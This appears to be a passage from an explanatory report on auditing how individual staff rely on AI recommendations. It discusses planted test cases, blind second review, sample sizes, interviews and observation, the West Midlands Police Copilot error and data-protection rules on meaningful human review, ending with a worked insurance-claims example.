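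All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 planted cancers that the clinic had missed, so the missed cancers were not simply too hard to see. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that its readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues think that this should have made the readers less careful, if anything, so it would not explain why they found more cancers.

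The mammograms also carried marks from computer-aided detection software, an older kind of AI output. Evans and colleagues did not separate cancers the software marked from those it missed, so their results do not show how much the radiologists relied on it. The method would still suit that question well, because the researchers knew the right answer for every case.

These studies concern searching images, which is a different task from checking a recommendation against a file. If the effect is similar, a caseworker who catches 88% of wrong outputs in a test with many errors might catch only 70% in live work. The same staff would also appear better at catching errors after an office switched to a less accurate system, because they would see more of them.

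Planting cases makes the errors staff encounter more common. Airports do it partly because the extra targets give screeners practice and keep them alert. An auditor who plants cases for only one month may find that staff do better in that month than in the rest of the year. It is safer to plant a few cases all year round.

Most other remedies have not worked well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, which in a benefits office would mean staff rejecting more correct outputs.

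### Blind second review

An organisation that does not want to plant cases can check real decisions through blind second review. An experienced colleague decides a sample of cases again from the same evidence, without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. The auditor then compares the two decisions with each other and with the output. This method involves no deception and tests staff on errors at the rate they actually occur. If the review happens before a decision takes effect, it can also protect the person the decision is about.

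The second reviewer also makes mistakes. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the second reviewer is wrong in 5%, independently of the AI. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer will disagree with about 59 outputs. Nine or ten of those outputs will be wrong, and the other 49 or 50 disagreements will be the reviewer's errors. An auditor who treated the second review as the right answer would therefore accuse staff of over-reliance mostly in cases where they had accepted a correct output.

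A third person should therefore settle the disagreements, without knowing who gave which answer. This removes most false accusations, but it does not reveal cases where the AI and the second reviewer were both wrong, because nobody sends those to the third person.

Blind second review also takes a lot of work. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 20 cases contains about two wrong outputs. An auditor who wanted to see how one caseworker handles 80 wrong outputs would need colleagues to decide about 800 cases again, but could instead plant 80 cases with wrong outputs.

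### How many wrong outputs it takes

Suppose a caseworker decides 200 cases a month using AI outputs, 10% of which are wrong, and catches 12 of the 20 wrong outputs, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval for the caseworker's true catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%. An auditor therefore can't tell from one month's results whether the caseworker misses most errors or only a fifth of them.

To plan a longer test, the auditor has to decide what size of difference matters and how often the test should detect it. The usual choice is 80% power, which means the test will detect a real difference of that size four times in five. The figures below also assume the usual 5% significance level and 200 cases a month.

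| What the auditor wants to distinguish | Wrong outputs per person | Time if 10% of outputs are wrong | Time if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who catches 60% from a colleague who catches 80% | 82 | 4 months | 3 years 5 months |
| A person who catches 60% from a colleague who catches 70% | 356 | 18 months | 15 years |
| A person who catches 60% from a fixed standard of 80% | 36 | 2 months | 18 months |

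Detecting a difference half as large takes more than four times as many cases. Comparing a person with a fixed standard takes fewer cases than comparing two colleagues, because only the person's own figure is uncertain, but somebody has to justify the standard. If it came from a laboratory test with many planted errors, staff could fail it while working normally.

These times also assume that the auditor knows which live outputs were wrong. The auditor always knows this for planted cases, and can plant more to shorten the test. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a caseworker meets about two wrong ones a month. Planting six more a month would provide 82 planted cases in about 14 months, but the caseworker would then meet four times as many errors as before. An auditor has to distort the work more when the AI is more accurate, because fewer errors occur without planting.

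Airports avoid this difficulty because screeners look at so many bags. In Buser and colleagues' study, the average screener saw 345 planted images every six months. These made up 2.9% of all images, so each screener checked about 12,000 bags. At the same rate, a caseworker who decides 1,200 cases in six months would see only about 35 planted cases.

The airport data show how many tests it takes to tell people apart. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of chance. They used a standard formula to predict the reliability of a longer test:

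new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test and k is how many times longer the new one is. If 100 planted images give a reliability of 0.7, then 400 give 2.8 / 3.1, or about 0.9.

Psychologists usually accept a reliability of 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result has consequences for the person tested. Across the eight half-years in the study, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required an average of 125 planted images per screener, 0.8 required 214 and 0.9 required 481. Most screeners saw too few in six months for their results to reach 0.9.

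The number of images needed rose with screeners' hit rates. In the last half-year, reaching 0.8 took 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. By then the average hit rate had passed 90%, so most scores were bunched near the top. Screeners may have become better at the job or come to recognise the stored images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

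### Testing fifty people at once

An auditor who tests every caseworker in an office will usually find apparent problems even if there are none. Suppose 50 caseworkers are equally good, and the auditor tests at the 5% level whether each differs from the office average. On average, two or three will seem to differ by chance. If the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm.

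One remedy is to require stronger evidence by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of people tested. Each test then uses a level of 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm in the office falls to about 5%. But each test must be longer, because an auditor needs about 178 wrong outputs per person instead of 82 to tell a 60% catch rate from an 80% one with the same power.

It takes less work to retest only the people whom the first round singled out, using new planted cases and ignoring their earlier scores. Each of the two or three people wrongly singled out has only a 5% chance of being wrongly singled out again, so this would happen to someone in about one office in eight. The first round will miss some people who have a real problem, so this approach is more suitable for offering training than for certifying that everyone is competent.

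The auditor should also expect the most extreme scores to exaggerate. The person at the bottom of the list is probably below average, but has probably also been unlucky. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking each person's score towards the group average:

adjusted rate = group average + reliability × (own rate − group average)

Suppose the office catches 70% of wrong outputs on average and people's true rates vary around this with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. When each person has seen 20 wrong outputs, chance adds about as much variation as the real differences do, so the reliability is 0.5. The caseworker who caught 12 of 20 has an adjusted rate of 65%, halfway between 60% and the average. After 80 wrong outputs the reliability is 0.8, and someone who caught 48 of them, also 60%, has an adjusted rate of 62%.

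Shrinkage protects people from being judged on one bad month, but it also makes a poor reviewer look closer to average until enough evidence has built up. This matters most for new staff, who have the fewest cases. An organisation that uses adjusted rates should therefore still read the files of a newcomer who misses several serious errors in the first few weeks. The average also has to come from people doing similar work, because shrinking a specialist's score towards a general team's average could make it less accurate.

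### Allowing for difficult cases

Catch rates are comparable only if people face errors of similar difficulty. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) advise airports to pool enough results, use a large and representative image library, and consider what makes an image difficult, such as the angle of the weapon and the clutter around it. In casework, difficulty might depend on the length of the file and how far into it the evidence against the output appears.

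The simplest solution is to give everyone the same planted cases, but staff may then warn each other. If the cases differ, the auditor can use colleagues' results to calculate how many errors an average colleague would have caught. Suppose colleagues catch 90% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones. One caseworker gets 15 easy errors and 5 hard ones, of which an average colleague would catch 15.5. Another gets 5 easy and 15 hard, of which an average colleague would catch 10.5. If both catch 13, they have the same catch rate, but the first caught 2.5 fewer than expected and the second 2.5 more.

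The adjustment depends on uncertain estimates. If only six colleagues have seen a planted case, nobody knows whether its catch rate is nearer 40% or 70%. A new case should therefore go to many people before it counts towards anyone's score.

### Protecting the people affected

No planted case should affect a real person. At the airport, screeners examined the real image again before the bag went on. Evans and colleagues gave planted mammograms fictitious names, dates of birth and identity numbers, and blocked official reports on them. They revealed a planted case to a radiologist only if the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it.

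A benefits office would have to stop a planted claim before it triggered a payment, a refusal letter or a referral to fraud investigators. It should also remove the claim from its published statistics and from any data it uses to retrain the AI. Planting closed cases with changed details is safer than altering outputs on live cases, because a real claimant could lose money if the software failed to withdraw the altered output.

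Planted cases also take time away from real claimants. Six a month, at 15 minutes each, take up an hour and a half of a caseworker's time. If staff have targets, planted cases should count towards them. Otherwise, the test will add to the pressure that may be causing over-reliance.

Staff should know that testing happens, who sees the results and what might follow from a low score, but not which cases are planted. The airport screeners knew that the software was monitoring them, and the radiologists had given written consent. Telling staff about the tests may make them more careful, but that extra care will last if testing is permanent. Employment and data protection law may also require notice. Staff who discover a secret test may become less willing to report their own mistakes, and the organisation would then lose another source of evidence.

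Planting cases is unacceptable where even a brief false alarm or failure to act could hurt someone. A fictitious report to a child-welfare hotline could send an investigator to a family's door. A false low score for a woman who has reported violence could leave her without police protection for a night. In an emergency department, an invented patient would take a doctor away from real ones. Planting is also impractical where staff have to interview the person, because a fictitious claimant cannot come to an appointment.

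In these settings, auditors have to use a simulated caseload. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times. They gave the radiologists no AI results the first time and sham results in the later sessions. Twelve of the sham results were deliberately wrong, with eight false positives and four false negatives. The first session provides the initial answers an auditor would need to calculate each radiologist's reliance.

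Twelve wrong results are still too few to judge one person. If someone resisted seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong results they would resist would run from about 28% to 85%. A simulated caseload could include many more wrong results, but its error rate would be even less realistic.

Stored files also leave out part of some jobs. During an ultrasound scan, a sonographer moves the probe and chooses what to record, so an AI suggestion could influence which images exist. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no experiment comparable to those in mammography has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan.

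A simulated caseload will probably overstate how many wrong outputs people catch at work, as the laboratory session did for mammograms. It may still show which people catch more than others. The airport scores overestimated how many real weapons screeners would find, but screeners who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests. An organisation could reasonably use a simulation to choose whom to train first, but not to promise the public a particular detection rate.

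## Interviews, observation and inquiries after a failure

A planted case can show that a caseworker accepted a wrong output, but not whether the caseworker trusted the system, ran out of time or lacked the authority to disagree. To find out, auditors have to ask staff, watch them work or read what they wrote.

Suppose a caseworker accepts an AI recommendation to refuse a disability benefit. Five methods could each add something to the log entry.

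| Method | What an auditor might learn |
|---|---|
| Survey | Half the office report that they rarely have time to read medical reports in full |
| Interview | The caseworker doubted the recommendation but did not want to ask a supervisor to approve an override |
| Observation | The caseworker read the recommendation first, then only the opening page of the medical report |
| Thinking aloud | The caseworker remarks that the system is usually right about back pain |
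| Case file | The decision letter cites a hospital visit that the AI summary left out |

Only the case file existed before the auditor arrived. With the other methods, staff know someone is studying them and may answer or act differently.

### What staff report about their own checking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked each person for three real examples of this use and kept 936. For each example, participants reported whether they had thought critically and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI.

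Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples, but some of them counted rewording a prompt or adjusting the tone of a draft, so the figure doesn't measure how often they checked outputs. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing an output with other sources, and 23 described checking the sources that the AI cited. The researchers also began by showing everyone examples of critical thinking, which may have encouraged people to claim it.

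In the survey, each extra point on a five-point scale of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task went with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Someone with a 60% chance of reporting it would have a 43% chance if they were one point more confident. People who were more confident in their own ability reported more critical thinking. General trust in generative AI made no measurable difference once the analysis included confidence about the particular task. An auditor would therefore learn more by asking staff how confident they are in the system's summaries of medical reports than by asking about AI in general. The survey cannot establish cause, though, because someone who skipped a check may later claim confidence to justify skipping it.

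Participants also explained why they had not thought critically. In their answers, 83 people mentioned trust in the AI, 55 said the task was trivial and 44 said they lacked time. Another 11 regarded checking as someone else's job, including a marketing writer whose colleagues verified the text later. A sales representative wrote, "I must reach a certain quota daily or risk losing my job". A course on the weaknesses of AI would do little to help this person. Fifty-eight participants said they found the AI's answers hard to judge, for example because they did not know the subject, and more time would do little to help them. These counts are probably too low, because people answered in their own words and may not have listed every reason.

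A survey can also reveal thinking that doesn't show in the work. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses a draft without editing it may have considered it carefully first. But their participants were mostly under 35, chose their own examples and worked in many occupations, so auditors should not apply the percentages to a benefits office.

Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, which helps when people describe different habits in the same words. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, studied social workers' use of AI transcription tools, which record conversations and draft notes from them. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland during 2025. Social workers had to sign off the notes, but how they checked them varied. The Probation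 Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes a finding that social workers took full responsibility for the tools but differed significantly in what they understood by a "human in the loop". Two social workers could both tell an auditor that they review every note, even if one compares it with the recording and the other only looks for spelling mistakes.

The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one interviewee described a note that wrongly indicated suicidal ideation. The client had never mentioned suicide, and the social worker found the error by checking. This is good evidence that such errors occur and that at least one person caught one. But people can't describe errors they failed to notice, so interviews will tend to make checking look more successful than it is.

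The problem is worse for errors that are hard to see in a single note. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article by one of the institute's staff, distinguishes the mistakes that social workers caught from subtle bias, which is harder to spot. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* describes research in which AI summaries of case notes used words such as "disabled" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. The summaries were more likely to omit similar needs among women or describe them in milder terms. Like the hiring and lending staff who saw an AI's recommendations one at a time, a social worker could truthfully tell an interviewer that she had seen no bias, even if it affected half her caseload. The research does not establish that councils' tools have this fault, because it is unclear which models councils use.

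Staff may also have reasons not to be frank. BASW reports that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for inaccuracies in AI-drafted records, so admitting to a skipped check is risky. An outside researcher who promises anonymity will probably hear more than an auditor who reports to the employer. The interviewees in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* came from authorities that were already piloting the tools, and their experience may differ from that of staff who received the tools later.

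An auditor can reduce some of these problems by asking about a particular recent case instead of usual practice. A question such as "What did you do with the note from Tuesday's visit?" is harder to answer with a general assurance, and the auditor can compare the reply with the note, the recording and the log.

### Watching radiologists at work

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is the most detailed observational study of professionals using AI. From January 2019, the researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours in a large US teaching hospital, watching 40 radiologists make over 1,000 diagnoses and conducting 33 interviews. The tools are now old and none generated text, but the study is still a good example of what observation can add to a log.

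One department had an AI tool for finding lung cancer, another for finding breast cancer and a third for estimating the age of children's bones. In all three, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result, and the two usually differed. A usage log would have recorded every radiologist opening the results as the hospital intended, but only the lung specialists regularly let the results affect their diagnoses.

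When the AI marked a spot the lung specialists had not noticed, the observers saw them zoom in on it, scroll through the neighbouring images, change the contrast and look at older scans. One radiologist had three such marks on a scan, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. The breast specialists, by contrast, usually glanced at an unexpected mark and dismissed it. The bone-age specialists looked again at the same X-ray and the same textbook pictures, and rarely changed their minds.

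Lebovitz and colleagues found no significant differences in attitudes to AI between the departments, so a survey of attitudes would not have predicted which one used the results. They suggest that three conditions may have mattered: how much the tool reduced radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and what else they could examine. Lung specialists could view detailed scans in many ways, while bone-age specialists had a single X-ray of a hand. The study covered only three departments, which differed in several ways, so it cannot separate the effects of these conditions.

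The researchers heard much of the radiologists' reasoning because the radiologists explained it to trainees as they worked. In most jobs, an auditor would have to ask staff to think aloud. Thinking aloud can reveal that a caseworker misunderstands a score, for example by taking a fraud rating of 80 to mean an 80% chance of fraud. It also slows people down, and a caseworker who has to give reasons may notice that they have none and go back to the file. Teaching may have had a similar effect on the radiologists.

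People take extra care when someone is watching. This may wear off over ten months, but auditors rarely stay that long. An auditor who watches someone for one morning will get a fair idea of what that person thinks a proper review involves. If the person leaves out the medical report even while being watched, that is an important finding, but a thorough review is only weak evidence of what they do on other days.

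Observation is also a poor way to measure how many errors someone catches. Lebovitz and colleagues saw an average of about 25 cases per radiologist, far too few to judge one person. The researchers also could not tell whether the breast specialists were right to ignore the AI, because they did not have the patients' long-term results.

### Reasoning that did not come from the output

Case files can contain evidence that a caseworker looked beyond the AI summary. If a decision letter relies on a fact that appears in the medical report but not in the summary, the caseworker must have got it elsewhere. For each caseworker, an auditor could choose 20 cases in which the summary omitted an important fact and count how often the caseworker mentions it. Someone who mentions it in three cases, when colleagues with similar cases mention it in about 12, may be working mainly from the summary.

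Auditors can use a fabricated fact in the opposite way. No genuine document contains it, so if it appears in a caseworker's letter, it almost certainly came from the AI, either directly or through a colleague who copied it.

Research on radiologists suggests that it is worth measuring how much staff use evidence other than the AI output. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists who saw an AI prediction remained active but engaged less with the patient's clinical history, and their assessments stayed closer to the prediction. An observer who judged their care by how busy they looked would have missed this. Some reduction is reasonable, because the history adds less when AI has made the image more informative, but the study estimated that the history's contribution fell by about 2.6 times the justified amount. An auditor should therefore expect staff with a good AI system to keep using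 the rest of the file where it matters, but not as much as they did before.

Written reasons can mislead auditors about how much a caseworker relied on the AI. A caseworker who bases a decision on the AI's recommendation and then looks for supporting facts can still write a convincing letter, while one who reads everything may write only two lines. If the AI also drafts the letter, the reasons in it may not be the caseworker's.

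### How working conditions produce reliance

Staff often explain their reliance by describing their job instead of the system. The breast specialists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study each assessed over 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per patient. One said of the AI's results, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it". A lung specialist, also under pressure, thought checking them was worth the extra time because the tool made up for his limitations.

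Time pressure can lead people to ignore outputs as well as accept them. The breast specialists had already reached a diagnosis, so ignoring the AI was quickest, whereas a caseworker who sees a recommendation before opening the file can usually respond fastest by accepting it. The order of work therefore probably affects whether a heavy caseload leads to over-reliance or under-reliance. Other factors matter too, since radiologists rarely adopted the bone-age tool's result even though the tool put it straight into their reports.

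Staff don't necessarily spend the time AI saves on checking its output. CASCAIDr reports that social workers' checks varied under extreme time pressure and that other demands from managers took up the time saved. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that councils' evaluations concentrated on efficiency. A council that measures only hours saved will count the time social workers gain by not checking notes as a benefit.

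Rules about explaining decisions can have a similar effect. Suppose a caseworker has seven hours to finish 40 files, four of them with wrong recommendations, and must spend ten minutes justifying each rejection. Rejecting all four adds 40 minutes of work, nearly the time allowed for four more files, while accepting them adds none. The Polish counsellors were in this position, since they had to justify every change to a profile but not an acceptance.

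Lebovitz and colleagues suggest the opposite, that professionals might examine the AI's results more closely if they had to explain why they overruled it. This is plausible for the breast specialists, who dismissed results with little thought. The rule could therefore help where staff reject outputs too easily but do harm where they accept them too easily, so an organisation needs to know which problem it has before it adds the form.

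Managers can also tell staff to follow an output. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a unit of the US insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length that an algorithm predicted. If this target applied to each patient, staff could vary a predicted 17-day stay by only about four hours, and an employee who thought a patient needed another week would have to miss the target to act on that view. UnitedHealth said that the algorithm was a guide and did not decide coverage.

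Interviews are the best way to discover pressures like these, but staff have an interest in blaming their workload. An auditor can test this explanation by checking whether people with lighter caseloads, or the same people in quieter weeks, open more of the evidence and catch more errors. If they do not, workload is probably not the main cause.

### The football match that never happened

Inquiries after a failure can combine all these kinds of evidence. In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should receive no tickets for a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. The advice went to the city council's safety advisory group, which makes recommendations about public events. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gave preliminary findings on how the force had reached its position.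 Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, and his team had interviewed 20 people, collected about 200 documents and watched recordings of six meetings.

On 24 October the force gave the group a written report saying that Maccabi Tel Aviv's last match in the UK was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. One interviewee told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke does not say who did the search or reproduce the question or Copilot's answer.

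The false match then got past several people who could have stopped it. The silver commander, the officer responsible for the operational plan, put it in the report. According to Cooke, the most senior level of the force appears to have approved the report. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating information, but some of the report's contents never went through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The chair planned to reconsider the decision based on the report, and could reasonably have assumed that the police had checked it.

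The chief constable, Craig Guildford, then made a second unchecked claim when he told the inspectors and a committee of MPs that the force had not used AI. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that he had blamed a Google search, then admitted in a letter that the false information came from Copilot. Steerpike, a column in *The Spectator*, quotes him as saying that he had "been advised" about the Google search and honestly believed it. An auditor who had interviewed only the chief constable would have recorded that the force did not use AI for this work. The inspectors learned otherwise because they also spoke to others. Inspectors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, who interviewed leaders about chat tools, had less chance to find out what clinicians did with particular answers.

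The inquiry also shows that people can easily overstate AI's part in a bad decision. The advisory group recommended the ban on 16 October, eight days before it received the report, and the police briefing on the day of the recommendation did not include the false match. Cooke thought the inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation, but he did not date the Copilot search.

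Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and attributes only the false match to AI. The report also claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed an earlier Maccabi Tel Aviv match in Amsterdam. The force's own records showed about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. The report described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into a river, but Dutch police had recorded one Maccabi fan being thrown into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias about the fans had affected the force's assessment. Officers who exaggerated what human sources told them might also have accepted a false match from a colleague. Sending the whole report through the intelligence team might have caught several of the eight errors, while banning Copilot would have removed only one.

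The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reports that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford. Once an error has drawn this much attention, everyone who missed it can look careless. Anyone with a list of past fixtures could have found the false match in a minute, but checking it is a much more obvious step to someone who knows which sentence is false than to an officer reading a long report before a deadline.

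Inquiries also depend on the records people kept. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police turned his handwritten notes into an email and then threw the notes away, and nobody recorded the meeting. Cooke found that officers had written up several key records long after the events. He also stressed that he was inspecting the force, not investigating individual officers, so his findings do not establish how any one officer usually treated Copilot's answers.

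An inquiry into a single failure can't show how often staff catch errors. Suppose officers in one force receive 40 false answers from Copilot in a year and catch 39, while officers in another receive 40 and catch none, but only one becomes public. The two inquiry reports could be almost identical. To tell the forces apart, an inspector would have to check the claims in a random sample of reports that nobody had complained about against the original sources. Cooke planned to visit six other forces for his wider inspection, which could at least show whether they validate their reports more carefully.

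## What an audit of individual reliance would contain

An audit of individual reliance would combine methods that researchers, airports and inspectors have mostly used separately. Data protection law supplies some of the criteria, because organisations have extra duties when they make a significant decision about someone without real human review.

### Legal tests of human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. An organisation cannot avoid the article by having an employee sign whatever the system recommends. In its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (AP) cites European guidelines under which the reviewer must be competent, consider all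 the relevant data and offer more than a "token gesture". AP published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

An auditor could test competence with questions that AP suggests for training, such as how the output would change if a certain variable changed and how often the algorithm is wrong. Written procedures are evidence of authority, but they can mislead. AP gives the example of a manager who sees that a monitoring system has flagged the wrong employee but has never been told how to correct the error.

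In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. The case concerned scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on a German court's description, which said that lenders refused loans "in almost all cases" where the score was too low. How often staff follow an output can therefore matter in law, although the court set no threshold. That frequency is still weak evidence of how much any one loan officer relies on the score.

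The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for evidence about individual cases in April 2023, when four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. Software had flagged the drivers, and Uber argued that two members of its risk team then made the final decision under protocols that required them to consider other facts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court held that three of the decisions were solely automated because Uber had not explained how its employees influenced them. The fourth driver had a personal interview before the decision, which made real human involvement plausible.

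Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, reports that the appeal court overturned the earlier ruling on this point and found the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint adds that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. Uber's protocols were not enough to win on this point, so an organisation in its position would need records of what reviewers did in the disputed cases.

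New UK rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect on 5 February 2026, as Leiu (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making*. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act as amended, applies the same test to the police and other law enforcement bodies.

In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says reviewers should be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. They must do this review before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of how they were involved. A signature alone would probably not be enough. The ICO closed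 its consultation on the draft on 29 May and plans to withdraw the previous version once it has finalised the new one (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

The ICO expects reviewers to meet these conditions in every decision, and regards occasional spot checks as insufficient because some people's cases would get no review. If one caseworker approves recommendations without reading the files, those decisions may be solely automated even though colleagues' decisions are not. The UK allows solely automated decisions, but organisations must provide safeguards, such as a way to contest them, and face tighter restrictions when they use health data. A disability benefits office could therefore be breaking the law only in that one caseworker's cases.

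The ICO has long taken a similar view. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records its advice that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement was a reason to ask for evidence of that assessment, and reviewers who could provide it would not be flagged.

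Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover human oversight of high-risk AI but do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

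Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Interface tests, training records and job descriptions would be natural evidence for both. A record of how many wrong outputs each person caught would be more convincing, but neither article explicitly requires one.

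### Choosing the decision and the right answer

Suppose a UK insurer employs 24 people to review home insurance claims for water damage. An AI system recommends paying or refusing each claim, and reviewers see the recommendation when they open the file. Each reviewer decides 200 claims a month, spending about 30 minutes on each. In validation, 8% of recommendations were wrong. The ICO lists the denial of insurance among the financial effects that can make a decision significant, so the insurer probably needs either meaningful human involvement or the safeguards for automated decisions.

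The auditor first chooses one decision to examine, here whether the policy covers the damage. The size of the payment is a separate decision and would need a different measure. A recommendation is right if it follows from the policy terms and the evidence on file at the time. Evidence that arrived later does not count, because the reviewer could not have used it.

The auditor should not judge reviewers by their office's usual practice. AP describes an intermediary that handles claims for insurers and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. If the auditor treated that office's past decisions as correct, a reviewer who wrongly refused claims would score well.

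To test the standard, two senior adjusters separately decide the same 60 closed claims. If they agree on 57 (95%), the auditor can conclude that most claims have a right answer and continue. Agreement on only 45 (75%) would be a reason to stop, because it is not far above the 58% expected if each adjuster refused 30% of claims at random. The insurer would have to clarify its rules before the audit continued, since a reviewer can't fairly be accused of accepting wrong recommendations when the experts disagree about which were wrong.

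### Checking and screening the records

Next, the auditor traces 50 claims through the system to check that it keeps the recommendation each reviewer saw, the final decision and the reviewer's name, for acceptances as well as overrides. If the software overwrites old recommendations, the auditor can conclude only that the insurer can't show what its reviewers did, and has to wait for better logs before assessing their reliance.

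A regulator may treat that gap as a problem in itself. The Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, lists AP's concerns in its response to the criticism, including that human intervention after an automated selection was not always meaningful, or that the office had been unable to show that it was. AP urged it to produce a plan for testing its selection tools by 1 December 2025.

Suppose the insurer's logs are good enough and cover six months, or 1,200 claims per reviewer. The typical reviewer overrode 108 recommendations (9%). Reviewer P overrode only 14. With 8% of recommendations wrong, P would have received about 96 wrong ones and accepted at least 82 of them. Reviewer Q overrode 108, the typical number, so Q's record looks normal.

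The auditor can conclude that P's claims deserve a closer look, but not that P defers to the AI. The auditor should first check whether the model changed during the six months and how the office allocates claims, since P may have had easier ones than colleagues. If specialists handle separate kinds of claim, the auditor should stop comparing staff across the whole office.

### Blind review and planted claims

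The auditor then picks 20 claims at random from each reviewer, 480 in all. An experienced adjuster does a blind second review of each claim, and a third person settles disagreements. Suppose 40 of the recommendations turn out to be wrong, and the reviewers had rejected 22 of them. The office's catch rate is then 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 71%. Reviewers also rejected 22 of the 440 correct recommendations.

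The auditor can conclude that the office misses a substantial share of wrong recommendations. Reviewers caught 22 errors but introduced 22 others, so the review left the office no more accurate than the AI alone. The review could still be worthwhile if the errors it caught were more serious than those it introduced. The sample contains fewer than two wrong recommendations per reviewer, too few to judge any individual. The auditor has to stop this step if reviewers often rely on unrecorded phone calls with customers, because the second adjuster would be deciding from different evidence.

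An auditor can assess individuals by planting false claims. Both regulators suggest a similar method, which they call mystery shopping. The AP describes introducing misleading data or outputs to check that reviewers detect the errors, and the ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, lists exercises with deliberately misleading information as an option. Neither regulator specifies how many test cases an organisation needs before it can judge one person.

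Over the next six months, each reviewer receives 100 closed claims with new names and dates. The AI originally got 60 of these wrong. For each reviewer, software randomly selects 40 of those 60 to show with the original wrong recommendation and shows the other 20 without one. The remaining 40 claims in the set come with correct recommendations. The auditor can reuse errors found in the blind review, as long as no reviewer receives a claim they have already decided. The insurer also hides the recommendation in some real claims, so that a missing recommendation doesn't reveal a test claim. AP suggests regularly having reviewers decide without the algorithm anyway, to keep the work from becoming routine.

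| | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 40) | Right recommendations rejected (of 40) | Right decisions with no recommendation (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer P | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Reviewer Q | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Average for all 24 reviewers | 22 | 2 | 16 |

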